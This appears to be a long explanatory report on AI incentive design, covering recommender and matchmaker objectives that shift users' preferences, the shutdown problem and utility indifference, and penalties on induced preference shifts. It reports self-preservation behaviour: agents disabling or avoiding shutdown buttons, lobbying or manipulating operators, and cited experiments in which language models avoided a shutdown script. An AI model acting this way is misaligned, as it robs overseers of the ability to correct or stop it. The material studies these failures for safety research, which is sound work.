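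The designers could collect better evidence by teaching some newcomers to use the mace in a tutorial, without a defeat, and watching what they buy. But they would first have to realise that skill was a proxy for the ranking, and they would need a similar experiment for every other proxy.

### Side effect or manipulation?

The researchers who had proposed the design partly accepted the criticism. They agreed that a system without a control incentive over a variable may still influence it as a side effect, especially when the variable and the score are statistically dependent. But they replied that the concept was meant to capture an agent's instrumental goals and does so correctly. To make the distinction clearer, they renamed it "instrumental control incentive" in *Agent Incentives*. The critics answered that "side effect" understates the danger, because the agent can learn to behave as if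 it were manipulating the variable on purpose.

Each side is right about a different version of the mace game. If players buy whatever they have learned to use, the extra $3 comes from teaching, and their inflated opinion of the mace is incidental influence. If they instead buy what they rank highest, but the matchmaker's model attributes those purchases to skill, the extra $3 comes from misleading them. In that case the matchmaker would still be rewarded for misleading players, because the designers removed the incentive from their diagram but not from the training data.

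The purchase records look the same whether skill or the ranking drives purchases, but the test that Kenton and colleagues proposed for goal-directed influence can separate the two. The test is to consider what the matchmaker would do if losing to a mace put players off maces. If skill drives purchases, sales would not change, and the matchmaker would keep choosing the mace. If the ranking drives them, mace sales would collapse, a model trained on the new records would predict fewer sales, and the matchmaker would stop favouring the mace. Its influence on people's opinions would then count as goal-directed. The test is easy to run in a simulation but hard on real players, because the designers would have to change how people react to defeat.

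Behaviour of this kind is common in ordinary reinforcement learning. In an actor-critic system, the critic learns to predict the reward of each action, and the actor picks the action with the highest prediction. The actor's score is that prediction, which doesn't depend on what happens after the action, so by the graphical test the actor has no instrumental control incentive over the state of the world. Yet Everitt and colleagues point out that it chooses actions as if it were trying to control that state, because the critic has learned which states bring reward. Kenton and colleagues show that the incentive does appear in a coarser diagram that treats the actor and critic as a single agent. The matchmaker and its purchase model are related in a similar way, so a designer who analyses only the matchmaker may miss an incentive that belongs to the pair.

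### Holding skill fixed as well

Another researcher suggested drawing skill as a separate node and holding it at its original value too. In the purchase formula, r and k are then both 0, so the prediction is $2 for either opponent, whatever the values of a and b. The designers no longer need to know whether skill or ranking drives purchases. This combination is also ordinary, since every newcomer has their original skill and ranking before the first match.

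The drawback is that the matchmaker gets no credit for teaching players. A match in which a novice learned to use a weapon they would enjoy for months would score no better than one in which they learned nothing. Any other proxy, such as the player's mood after losing, would also have to be held fixed, which would remove another way for a good match to raise the score.

Holding more of the player's traits fixed doesn't make the remaining ways of influencing purchases harmless, either. Suppose some opponents steal everything a defeated player owns. The player must then buy replacements, whatever their skill or opinions, so a matchmaker scored on purchases would prefer those opponents. The designers could hold possessions fixed too, and keep adding traits until the choice of opponent had no effect on the predicted purchase. The same researcher observed that it would then be simpler to pick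 opponents at random.

### Impact incentives

Carey's impact incentive covers side effects as well as deliberate influence. Formally, there is an impact incentive on a variable W, relative to a baseline policy π′, if

    E[ δ(W under π, W under π′) ] > c     for every optimal policy π

Here δ measures the distance between the two values of W under the same chance events, and c is a positive threshold.

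In the mace game, suppose the baseline matchmaker always picks the longsword. The distance is 1 if the player's ranking differs from the one the baseline would have produced and 0 otherwise, and the threshold is 0.5. If the indifferent matchmaker's model gives skill any positive weight, its only optimal policy is to pick the mace every time. The expected distance is then 1, which is above the threshold, so there is an impact incentive. This holds whether the extra money comes from skill or from the inflated ranking, so a designer can detect the problem without settling the dispute about side effects.

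The two-sword game has no impact incentive, because the two opponents tie. Always picking the longsword is one of the optimal policies, and its distance from the baseline is zero. The definition therefore misses a matchmaker that breaks the tie the other way. It also doesn't cover influence unrelated to the score. If the designers choose between the longsword and the mace at random, no impact incentive exists, but half of all newcomers still end up overrating the mace.

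Whether the distance exceeds the threshold also depends on the baseline. If the baseline in the mace game were random choice instead of the longsword, the expected distance would be 0.5, which doesn't exceed the threshold, even with the same matchmaker and players. *Reward Hacking from a Causal Perspective* calls the rigorous definition and measurement of impact an open question.

### The most interesting post is also the most radicalising

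The same pattern can arise without a misleading purchase model. Carey's example is persuasive videos that a user would click on even before the videos had changed their preferences. The radicalising content that Farquhar and colleagues describe is a more worrying version. This content best suits the user's unchanged views, so every optimal policy of a path-specific recommender shows it. That creates an impact incentive on those views relative to a baseline such as showing posts in order of date.

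The overlap doesn't have to be complete. Suppose the average post makes readers' views neither more nor less extreme, and the correlation between how interesting a post is and how much it radicalises readers is only 0.3. If both qualities follow a bell curve, choosing the most interesting post from a larger supply has the following results, in standard deviations above the average post.

| Posts to choose from | Interest of the chosen post | Average radicalising effect |
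|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.97 |

With only one post available, the recommender has no choice to make and on average does not radicalise the user. As the number of posts grows, it serves the user's existing interests better and radicalises the user more, in fixed proportion. Its score does not include the change in views. Carey mentions one possible remedy, *quantilisation*, which limits how far a policy may depart from a trusted baseline. A recommender that picked at random from the most interesting tenth of the posts would have an average radicalising effect of about 0.53 however many posts it had, but its picks would be somewhat less interesting.

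### Random and systematic side effects

The difference between random and selected content becomes much larger over a hundred posts. Suppose the posts' effects add up and a typical post moves the reader one unit in either direction. After 100 random posts, the average reader has not moved, because pushes in opposite directions cancel out. If each post is instead the most interesting of a hundred, the average reader moves about 75 units towards the extreme. Four times as many such posts would move the average reader four times as far.

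Random effects cancel only in part. After those 100 random posts, a typical reader is still about 10 units from where they started. Some readers move in one direction and some in the other, so an average over all of them would hide this drift. It grows with the square root of the number of posts, so it falls further behind the systematic drift as the number of posts increases. Some changes also can't cancel because nothing reverses them. If one panda post makes a visitor a permanent enthusiast, showing pandas at random only delays that change.

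Updating the baseline at each decision, as Farquhar and colleagues' fixed-state version does, can make systematic drift worse. Suppose today's most interesting post makes a user slightly more extreme. Tomorrow the recommender takes the new views as given and picks the post that suits them best, which may be more extreme. The recommender doesn't gain at any step from the change it causes, but the user's views can still move a long way. Keeping the baseline at the user's views on the first day would prevent this, but that baseline goes out of date.

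Farquhar and colleagues suggest that path-specific agents could help researchers study such side effects. An experiment could run three recommenders on similar users: an ordinary one, a path-specific one and one that picks posts at random. If the path-specific objective removed the incentive, proxies included, any consistent drift it caused beyond the random recommender's would be a side effect of choosing posts well. The further drift under the ordinary recommender would indicate how much the incentive added.

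## A shutdown button that the agent gains nothing by pressing or blocking

Researchers designed indifferent objectives for shutdown buttons about ten years before they applied them to users' preferences. Because a button press is much simpler to protect than a person's opinions, researchers can prove what indifference achieves and show its failures in examples small enough to check by hand.

The *shutdown problem* is to design a capable agent that stops when someone presses its button and otherwise leaves the button alone. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, explains why an agent scored on making paperclips will resist shutdown by default. The agent makes fewer paperclips once it is off, so anything that makes a press less likely raises its expected score, even if it has no wish to survive. It might disable the button, build a copy of itself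 without one, or persuade its operators that nothing is wrong. Because the agent could resist by influencing its operators' beliefs, the shutdown problem is partly about manipulation.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, set five requirements for the agent's objective:

1. The agent shuts down after a press.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to cause one.
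4. Any new agents it builds also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

They considered penalties for deceiving the operators or blocking the button, but rejected them because an agent that would still gain from a false belief has a reason to look for ways to produce it that the penalty's definition of deception doesn't cover. They compare adding such a penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element to counteract the heating coil. Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, argues similarly that if an agent could gain unlimited reward by getting its operators to upload an easier goal, it would be strongly motivated to find gaps in any penalty. The argument applies most to very capable agents, because a weak one may never find the gaps.

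### The correction term

The obvious objective gives the agent its normal utility if nobody presses the button and a shutdown utility if somebody does. One of the two is usually larger, so the agent has a reason to influence whether somebody presses the button. In an invented example, honest work has a normal utility of 10. Hiding a fault from the operators makes a press less likely, and behaving alarmingly makes it more likely. Both take effort, so each has a normal utility of 9.

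| First action | Chance of a press | Normal utility | Expected score if shutdown is worth 2 | Expected score if shutdown is worth 20 | Expected score with the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work honestly | 50% | 10 | 6 | 15 | **10** |
| Hide a fault | 10% | 9 | **8.3** | 10.1 | 9 |
| Behave alarmingly | 90% | 9 | 2.7 | **18.9** | 9 |

If shutdown is worth 2, the agent hides the fault. If shutdown is worth 20, it frightens its operators into pressing the button.

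*Utility indifference*, which Stuart Armstrong first proposed in 2010, adds a compensating reward so that the agent expects the same score with or without a press. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the agent takes a first action *a*, sees whether anyone has pressed the button, and then takes a second action. Its score is

    U_N             if nobody presses the button
    U_S + f(a)      if somebody presses it

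    f(a) = E[ U_N | no press; a ] − E[ U_S | press; a ]

Here U_N is the normal utility and U_S is the shutdown utility. The first part of the correction f(a) makes up for the normal utility the agent loses when the button is pressed. The second part cancels the utility it expects from shutting down.

With shutdown worth 2, the correction for honest work is 10 − 2 = 8, so the agent scores 10 if nobody presses the button and 2 + 8 = 10 if somebody does. For either kind of manipulation, the correction is 7 and the score is 9 with or without a press. The chance of a press no longer affects the score, so the agent works honestly. It also shuts down after a press, because the correction is then fixed and only the shutdown utility depends on what it does next.

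In this small example, a fixed shutdown utility of 10 would also work. But if the agent won a lottery, an example from Soares and colleagues, 10 would be too low and the agent would start to resist shutdown. A simulation in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) shows how exact such a value must be. An agent runs a car factory for 25 time steps and gets a reward of 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. After the sixth step, the public presses a button that changes the reward for petrol cars to −2. In any step, the agent can build nine cars instead of ten and use the spare resources to lobby for an earlier or later press. At one level of lobbying power, it refrains from lobbying only if the reward for an electric car after the press is exactly 2. If that reward is 1.5, the agent lobbies for a later press, and if it is 2.5, for an earlier one.

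A correction that the agent calculates at the moment of the press stops all lobbying at every level of power Holtman tried. The public presses the button after the sixth step, and the factory switches to electric cars.

Soares and colleagues proved a more general result for their own version. Until the agent sees whether anyone has pressed the button, it acts exactly like one that pursues only its normal goal and believes nobody will press. It therefore has no reason to interfere with its operators' decision, but also none to prepare for it.

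### Unstoppable machines and spare parts

Suppose the agent is writing software for heavy machinery. Software that obeys a shutdown command takes slightly longer to write, so the normal utility is 9.9 instead of 10. If the software didn't obey the command, the machines would keep running after the button was pressed, and the shutdown utility would fall from 2 to −1,000.

| Software | Normal utility | Shutdown utility | Correction | Score after a press |
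|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys shutdown | 9.9 | 2 | 7.9 | 9.9 |
| Ignores shutdown | 10 | −1,000 | 1,010 | **10** |

The agent writes the software that ignores shutdown, because the correction fully offsets the utility it would lose if the button were pressed. Soares and colleagues proved that this happens no matter how small the gain in normal utility or how large the loss in shutdown utility. The objective therefore fails their fourth requirement. They suspect that the failure is central to the balancing method, because the agent cannot behave exactly as its normal goal requires and also sacrifice any normal utility to remain easy to stop.

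The agent can also neglect the button itself. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines agents that learn what people want by watching them, an approach called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). In Carey's example, one agent in ten has a sign error in its reward function. Every agent must obey a shutdown order once it reaches the state where the button works, but it can take a route around that state. A simple form of utility indifference makes shutdown worth as much to the agent as the reward it would otherwise have expected from that state onwards.

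The outcome then depends on a trivial gain or loss to the agent. If the agent loses slightly by avoiding the button, even a faulty agent takes the route past it, and people can stop the agent and gain on average. If the agent gains slightly by reusing the button's parts, it avoids the button. Faulty agents then cause people a loss of 50 in 5% of cases, an average loss of 2.5, which is more than the game can ever earn them. This is analogous to incidental influence, because the agent gains only from the spare parts, not from being hard to stop.

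Carey also considers compensating the agent for the whole route instead, so that it is indifferent between keeping the button and avoiding it. But then the objective doesn't determine which it chooses. Breaking ties by deferring to people would make the agent defer wherever it could be shut down, which defeats the purpose of giving it any autonomy.

In the car factory, Holtman let the agent press or disable the button in the third step, but doing either changed that step's production. The agent left the button alone when production would be 99% of normal, and either pressed or disabled it when production would be 101%. Its behaviour changes at exactly 100%. Holtman recommends making the button take a lot of resources to disable. The agent could be built to run only while it keeps receiving signed messages of permission from a remote centre, so that disabling the button would require cracking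 the encryption or attacking the centre.

### Adding a penalty for neglect

A physical safeguard can't cover everything the agent will need after a press. In another of Holtman's simulations, the factory will lose its ability to build electric cars in the tenth step unless the agent gives up one car in the third. The indifferent agent doesn't give up the car, so after the press it builds electric cars for only three steps and then stands idle for the rest of the run.

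Holtman's remedy is an explicit penalty of 10,000 points whenever the factory is in a state from which an agent with the post-press goal could not achieve some minimum. With this penalty, the agent gives up the car. It also stops building a second petrol-car line that ignores stop signals, which the indifferent agent had considered just as good as a stoppable one. The penalty does not depend on when the button is pressed, so it does not bring back the lobbying.

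This design combines an indifferent objective with an averse one. Indifference removes the incentive to influence the public's decision, and the penalty makes the agent keep the means of obeying that decision. The penalty still has gaps. For example, if the second line builds only engines, the agent has no reason to make that line stoppable, because the post-press goal counts only finished cars.

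An alternative is to make the compensation slightly incomplete. When Holtman reduced the correction by a tenth, the agent chose the stoppable line without any penalty, but it also lobbied a little. Armstrong (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, proves a related trade-off for an agent that changes goals at a fixed time. With exact compensation, the agent would be content to delete itself and hand over to a new agent that never changes goals. If a small share of the new goal's value remains uncompensated, the agent prefers to protect the change. But whatever the size of that share, there are goals for which it distorts the agent's behaviour before the change.

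### Managing the news

Soares and colleagues found a second flaw, unrelated to neglect. Suppose the agent's normal utility will be 10 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent only watches the coin, its expected utility is 5. It could instead build an arm that presses the button after tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the expected normal utility without a press would be 10. The correction raises the score after a press to 10 as well, so the agent builds the arm because it then expects 10 instead of 5.

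The coin still lands tails half the time. With the correction, the agent gains nothing by changing how likely a press is, but it can still gain by changing which outcomes coincide with a press. Philosophers call this behaviour *managing the news*, because the agent arranges to receive good news without making good outcomes more likely.

This problem is worse when people control the button. An agent that can't reach the button might commit itself to doing something destructive after any bad luck, so that its operators will press it. If the operators tend to press the button after events that the agent counts as good news, the objective gives the agent an incentive to manipulate them into changing that tendency, even though it was intended to remove such incentives.

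One of several proposed ways around this problem gives the two cases fixed weights, say 75% for no press and 25% for a press, whatever their real probabilities. Arbital shows that this doesn't help. If an asteroid is almost certain to hit the Earth, the agent can commit to pressing the button if the asteroid hits. Worlds without a press, in which the asteroid misses, then carry 75% of the weight in its score.

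*Causal indifference*, which Arbital credits to Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor, instead scores each plan in two imagined worlds, one where something outside the agent's control keeps the button unpressed and one where something outside its control presses it. The arm is useless because the coin is fair in both worlds. The agent also prepares for a press, since in the machinery example, with equal weights, software that obeys shutdown scores 9.9 + 2 = 11.9, while software that ignores it scores 10 − 1,000 = −990.

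The drawback is that the imagined worlds can differ from the real one. In reality, people usually press the button because they have noticed something wrong, and an agent that reasons this way ignores that connection. Arbital reports a suspicion that such an agent might treat the actual world as nearly impossible and misbehave. Armstrong describes a version with real events, in which rare quantum accidents either press the button or block a press. The agent cares only about what happens after these accidents, and people cannot affect the accidents, so it has no reason to influence anybody. However, when a person is about to press the button, the agent may devote half its effort to preparing for an accident that blocks the press.

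Holtman's correction avoids the coin problem more simply. The agent calculates its compensation from the situation at the moment of the button press, when the coin has already landed. After tails, the agent expects nothing more from its normal goal, so its compensation is 0, and building the arm is worth 5, the same as watching.

### The human has to stay vigilant

Each of these corrections concerns the agent's incentives. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, ask what else must be true for people to be in control. Their running example is a chatbot trained to keep users talking, which could shape the conversation so that a user never asks it to stop, or open a new window when they do. They require three things:

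- The agent is *obedient* if it and any agents it has created shut down on request.
- The human is *vigilant* if they request shutdown whenever, on the information they have, they would expect to be better off with the agent shut down. Asking too often is allowed.
- The agent is *cautious* if shutting it down would not, on average, leave the human worse off than a neutral level. Otherwise, it could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable.

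Carey and Everitt prove that if all three hold, the human does at least as well as the neutral level. They also prove that utility indifference leads to this result under four conditions. The most important is that whatever the agent does in pursuit of its normal goal must leave the human vigilant. After acting on that goal, the agent must still be able to fully shut down itself and any agents it has built. Both a request to stop and a request to continue must remain possible whatever the agent does. Finally, shutdown must be harmless enough under every policy to guarantee caution.

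Even then, the guarantee covers only requests that people would actually make under the agent's policy, not a request that someone makes out of character, for instance after a change of mind that was unexpected under that policy. Causal indifference does better because it leads to full obedience. It requires only that some obedient policy exists, since the agent will avoid actions that make obedience impossible, but the human must still stay vigilant.

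Carey and Everitt call vigilance a bridging assumption because nothing in either objective makes it true. They give an example where it fails. A person is equally likely to want a system shut down or kept running, and they ask for what they want if the system does not manipulate them. The system gets a little extra normal reward for manipulating them, and a manipulated person sometimes fails to ask for shutdown when they need it. Under both utility indifference and causal indifference, the system manipulates the person and then obeys. The person gets −1/4 on average, whereas shutting the system down would have given them 0.

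The system gains nothing when the person does not ask it to stop. It manipulates them for another reason, and the change in what they ask for is a side effect. Similarly, a companion chatbot could use emotional conversation that keeps users interested but also makes them less willing to notice that it is harming them. They would then ask it to stop too rarely, even though it would comply whenever they asked.

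Carey and Everitt instead propose a constraint. The agent maximises its normal reward only among policies that are obedient and cautious and that keep the human vigilant, so it will follow such a policy if one exists. But vigilance and caution depend on what is really good for the human. Designers who could specify that might as well build an agent to pursue it directly, and would have much less need to give it instructions. In practice they would need approximations, such as training the agent to explain the consequences of its plans, or having other AI systems debate them.

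### An agent that cares whether its button has been tampered with

An agent could instead count tampering itself as a reason against an option. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) examines a 2024 theorem by Elliott Thornley whose assumptions rule this out. Thornley's agent can leave its shutdown button alone, prevent a press or press the button itself. Preventing lowers the chance of a press, but not to zero, and pressing raises it.

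Five of the theorem's six premises concern consistent preferences and planning ahead. The sixth, *Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation*, is that the agent does not prefer one history to another if they differ only in what the agent did to its button. Together, the premises imply that an agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what happens without one, and to cause a press if it prefers what happens after one.

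Suppose continuing is worth 10 to the agent and shutting down is worth 2. The shutdown button has a 10% chance of being pressed if the agent tries to block it, 50% if the agent leaves it alone, and 90% if the agent tries to get it pressed. The expected scores are 9.2, 6 and 2.8, so the agent tries to block the button. If shutting down is worth 12 instead, the scores are 10.2, 11 and 11.8, so the agent tries to get it pressed. Utility indifference aims to make the two outcomes worth exactly the same, which is the only case where the agent gains nothing by influencing the button.

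Dropping the sixth premise allows a different solution, which is to penalize the agent for its own tampering. With a penalty of 4, preventing is worth 5.2 in the first case, so the agent leaves the button alone. Any penalty above 3.2 would have the same effect. Once the correction term removes the main incentive, a much smaller penalty is enough, as with the news recommender. An agent that could still gain 0.01 from the button's parts would need a penalty only slightly above 0.01.

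Thorstad argues that the theorem does not support the claim that an AI system about to cause an existential catastrophe would be hard to shut down. His reason is that the theorem leaves out what happens when people ask the agent to stop. Only one of his two replies drops the premise.

One can accept the premise and reply that a shutdown request changes the agent's beliefs. If people urgently ask a system to stop, their request is evidence that continuing would be bad. The agent may lower its estimate of the value of continuing from 10 to below 2 and so prefer to shut down. CIRL relies on this mechanism. Carey's faulty agents show its weakness, because an agent with a sign error can understand what people want and still draw the wrong conclusion about what to do.

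The other reply is that an agent may care about the request itself. Thorstad compares this to his dog, which wants to eat something it shouldn't but drops it when told to. An agent that respects people's wishes would not regard a history in which it defied a request as equal to one in which it complied, even if everything else were the same, so the sixth premise would be false.

Thornley defended the premise by arguing that it would be difficult to train agents to be averse to manipulating their buttons. Thorstad answers that agents would need this specific training only if they were otherwise willing to cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning, and that this assumption needs its own defence. This is a fair objection to the theorem as an argument about catastrophe. It is less reassuring about manipulation, because both replies assume that the operators have made a request. A system that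 misleads its operators before they become worried may never receive a request, and so would have no warning to learn from or order to defy. Designers would therefore have to make it averse to misleading people as well.

Experiments suggest that instructions can make tampering count against an option, though they work better in some models than in others. In a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues that Thorstad describes, language models solved a series of maths problems and were told partway through that their next step would trigger a shutdown script. Three of the thirteen models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply reduced this rate to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction reduced its rate to 2%. Researchers at DeepMind found that three leading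 models stopped resisting altogether once the instruction explained how to comply. These tests involved no serious harm, and the models had reason to treat finishing the problems as their job.

Thorstad also criticises a more radical kind of indifference, inspired by Thornley's work. The designers train an agent to have no preference between shorter and longer runs, so that it gains nothing by delaying shutdown. In one of his examples, an agent collects coins for two time steps, or for five if it presses a button that delays shutdown. The trained agent chooses at random whether to press the button, no matter how many more coins it could collect by doing so. This is a serious drawback if a longer run would be useful and nobody objects. Utility indifference avoids it in principle, because the agent pursues its normal goal in full until somebody presses the shutdown button.

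### From a button to a person's preferences

The button and the user's preferences play the same part in their respective designs.

| Shutdown button | User's preferences |
|---|---|
| The agent should gain nothing by causing or preventing a press | The recommender should gain nothing by changing what the user wants |
| A correction term makes the expected score equal with and without a press | An imputed baseline gives each plan the score it would have if the user's preferences had not been affected |
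| The agent plans as if nobody will press the button | The recommender plans for a user whose preferences it does not affect |
| The agent dismantles the button because it can use the parts | The recommender makes a reader fearful because vivid stories get more clicks |
| The agent builds an arm that ties a press to bad luck | The matchmaker picks a mace, which ties the player's ranking to a new skill |
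| A cost on tampering protects the button | A cost on influence protects the preferences |

In the arm and mace examples, the calculation holds one variable fixed, but something connected to that variable still affects the score. The agent with the arm creates the connection because doing so raises its score, while the matchmaker learns from data in which the connection already exists.

The parallel is weaker for measurement. A press is a single event that a sensor can record, and the designer has to compare only two cases. A user has many preferences, which change by degrees and are partly hidden, so the designer would need a forecast for each of them at every moment. The button also has a known default, unpressed, and an agent can leave it alone. Preferences have no such default. They change all the time for reasons unrelated to the system, and anything a recommender shows people might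 change them.

A recommender can calculate its score from imputed preferences, ignoring changes in its user's tastes, and still provide a service, but a shutdown button is useless if the agent ignores it. Armstrong describes an objective that depends on whether people *would have* pressed the button if the agent had followed some default policy, such as doing nothing. This closely resembles an imputed baseline, and it removes any incentive to influence the actual press. But Armstrong points out that it also prevents people from controlling the agent through the actual press.

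Neglect of a button is also easier to penalise than neglect of preferences. Engineers can describe a working button and test it, and Holtman could specify a minimum that the factory must be able to achieve after a press. A similar penalty for preferences would require someone to say which preferences count as damaged, and the lack of an agreed answer was the main argument for indifference.

The button avoids this difficulty only until someone has to decide whether to press it. That decision depends on what the person believes about the agent and wants from it, and the agent can change both without tampering with the button.

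## A recommender penalised for shifting its users' preferences

Any working recommender changes its users a little. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that choosing one recommender over another therefore also means choosing how to change people. They propose that a platform predict these changes before it releases a recommender, compare them with changes it has some reason to trust, and subtract the difference from the recommender's score, which makes the objective averse to influence.

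### Predicting what a new recommender would do to people

A platform's logs record what each user saw and chose, but not what the user wanted. To infer preferences from choices, Carroll and colleagues assume that people usually pick the items that suit them best, with some randomness. They represent the user's preferences *u* and an item *x* as vectors (lists of numbers). The item's value to the user is the dot product x·u, which is high when the two vectors point in the same direction.

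1. A neural network reads a user's past selections and choices and estimates the user's next preferences.
2. The choice rule turns this estimate into a probability for each item on offer. Training adjusts the network until the choices that users really made come out as likely.
3. To try out a new recommender, a simulation lets it offer a selection, draws a choice from the predicted probabilities, adds both to the history and repeats. The average over many runs is the forecast.
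4. Two more networks estimate what the same user would have come to prefer under a different recommender. One works back from later behaviour to the user's initial preferences, and the other runs forward from there.

This model has to capture how posts change people, which the frozen preference model described earlier had to leave out. Capturing this requires logs from recommenders that differed enough to change people in different ways.

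The method also depends on the choice rule, because different preferences can lead to the same choices. When Carroll and colleagues gave the network a moderately wrong rule, its estimates stayed close to the best possible ones. A more distorted rule made the estimates worse, but it also made the network worse at predicting choices, which a platform could notice in its own data.

### Safe shifts and the penalised score

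Rather than define harmful change, Carroll and colleagues name some *safe shifts*, changes that they trust not to be especially harmful, and treat large departures from these as suspect. One candidate is no change from the initial preferences. The other is the "natural" shift, which would ideally be how a person's preferences would develop if the person could see and take in everything available. Since nobody can do that, they use the preferences that the person would develop under a recommender that shows items at random.

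Let x be the item the user chooses at some step, u the user's preferences at that step, u₀ their initial preferences and n the preferences they would have by then under the random recommender. Carroll and colleagues measure the distance from each safe shift by how much more the user values the chosen item than the unshifted user would have:

    distance from initial preferences = sum of (x·u − x·u₀)
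    distance from natural preferences = sum of (x·u − x·n)

Subtracting these distances from engagement, with weights ν₁ and ν₂, gives

    score = sum of [ (1 − ν₁ − ν₂) x·u + ν₁ x·u₀ + ν₂ x·n ]

The penalised score is therefore a weighted average of three valuations of the same item. Carroll and colleagues weight the three equally (ν₁ = ν₂ = 1/3), which they describe as hedging between several reasonable definitions of value.

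This looks much like an indifferent objective, since both use the preferences of an unshifted user. But here the real user chooses the item, and only the value of that choice is judged using the unshifted user's preferences. In a path-specific objective, the imputed user both chooses the item and values it, so the real user's preferences play no part.

Suppose a page offers one cat post and one panda post, and a visitor initially values the cat post at 5 and the panda post at 2. If the site makes the visitor prefer pandas, they value the panda post at 7.

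| | Unchanged visitor | Converted visitor |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen post | Cat | Panda |
| Value under present preferences | 5 | **7** |
| Value under initial preferences | **5** | 2 |
| Average of the two | **5** | 4.5 |
| Indifferent score of the page | 5 | 5 |

The indifferent score is the same in both columns because the imputed visitor picks the cat post either way. Under the initial preferences, conversion lowers the score by 3 points because it leads the visitor to a post they would originally have valued less.

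The average is only slightly higher when the recommender leaves the visitor alone. If converted visitors valued the panda post at 9, the average would be 5.5 and conversion would again score higher. Conversion would also score higher on a page with only panda posts. The visitor would then pick a panda post whether or not they had been converted, and its value under their initial preferences would be 2 either way, so only their present preferences would change the average. An objective of this kind reduces the incentive to shift users' preferences but does not necessarily remove it.

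### What the penalty changed

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, because nobody can check an estimate against a real person's true preferences. The simulation represents preferences and items as directions on a circle, and each choice adds between −1 and 1 to the score, depending on how closely the item matches the user's preferences. Users start near 130 degrees. At each step, their preferences tend to move towards those they expect the feed to satisfy, and they expect future feeds to resemble the most common items in the present one.

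The researchers also gave the recommender an incentive to shift users' preferences. Users choose more predictably when their preferences are near 80 or 270 degrees, and most predictably near 270, so a recommender can score higher by moving them there. Under the random recommender, users' preferences drift towards 80 degrees.

The researchers trained the user model on 7,500 simulated histories of ten steps each and checked it on another 2,500. In the first experiment, however, the recommenders trained directly on the simulated users, and the researchers scored the recommenders using the users' true preferences. The results are averages over 1,000 runs.

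| Recommender | Engagement | Value under initial preferences | Value under natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | **7.49** | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | **6.21** | **4.57** | **16.05** |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon recommender moved users' preferences far from where they began and concentrated them in one region of the circle. Users engaged heavily with items that, judged by their initial preferences, were on average worthless.

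The short-sighted recommender counts only immediate engagement, so its objective doesn't reward planning a shift, but it still moved users in the same direction. The gap between engagement and value under the initial preferences was 3.72 for this recommender and 7.57 for the long-horizon one. By that measure, about half of the shift remained without the incentive to plan it. The proportion depends on how these simulated users adapt to their feeds, and real users may differ.

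With the penalty, the long-horizon recommender's choices suited users' initial preferences far better, but engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, a loss of almost 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, though few companies would agree. Compared with the unpenalised short-sighted recommender, the loss is about 8%.

The penalty helped the short-sighted recommender less, whose behaviour Carroll and colleagues describe as somewhat arbitrary. A recommender needs no foresight to be indifferent to later changes in users' preferences, but it has to predict those changes to avoid causing them.

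The score of 6.21 under initial preferences is higher than the engagement score of 5.28, so the distance from the initial preferences is negative, which a true distance can't be. Users' preferences had changed somewhat, and on average the items they chose suited their former preferences better than their present ones. A recommender that keeps serving users' former preferences isn't obviously a success. The highest sum is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the penalised recommender was trained to maximise it. The experiment shows that training can find a policy with much smaller shifts, but not that its users are better off.

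### Training on a learned model of the users

A real platform would not have access to its users' true preferences, and might not want to train an unsafe recommender on real users. Carroll and colleagues therefore repeated the long-horizon training on their learned user model, and compared the true sums with the model's estimates.

| Trained on | Penalty | True sum | Estimated sum |
|---|---|---|---|
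| The simulated users | No | 6.33 | 8.91 |
| The simulated users | Yes | 16.05 | 14.87 |
| The learned model | No | 3.36 | 7.17 |
| The learned model | Yes | 15.52 | 15.15 |

The penalised recommender trained only on the learned model did almost as well with the simulated users as the one trained directly on those users. The estimates also ranked both penalised recommenders above both unpenalised ones, but put the two penalised ones in the wrong order.

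The errors are less reassuring, because they made the recommenders that shifted users most look better than they were. For the unpenalised recommender trained on the learned model, the estimated value under natural preferences was 1.48, while the true value was −1.83. One likely reason is that the logs came from recommenders that chose at random or nearly at random, and strong steering produces histories unlike any in those logs. A platform could use such estimates to compare recommenders, but it should not trust an estimate that a particular shift is small.

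### Evidence since 2022

No experiment appears to have tried a penalty on preference shifts with real users. Later work bears on parts of the method instead.

*SimUSER* (2025) tests recommenders on users simulated by language models, which could be another way to predict shifts before release. In one test, 50 simulated users scrolled through a film service that recommended only action and horror, and rated 500 randomly selected films along the way. After more than 20 pages, they tended to rate the genres they had seen most higher and very different genres lower. People show a similar exposure effect, so the direction is plausible. But a language model may reproduce the effect because its training data describe it, and agreement on the direction of a shift is weak evidence of its size.

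Users may also resist a recommender's influence. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models users who sometimes ignore recommendations on purpose to keep their opinions from drifting too far from where they started. A forecast that assumes users accept whatever they see would overestimate how far these users' opinions shift, and a recommender penalised on that forecast would give up engagement to prevent changes the users would have prevented themselves. The result is theoretical, so it doesn't establish how common such resistance is.

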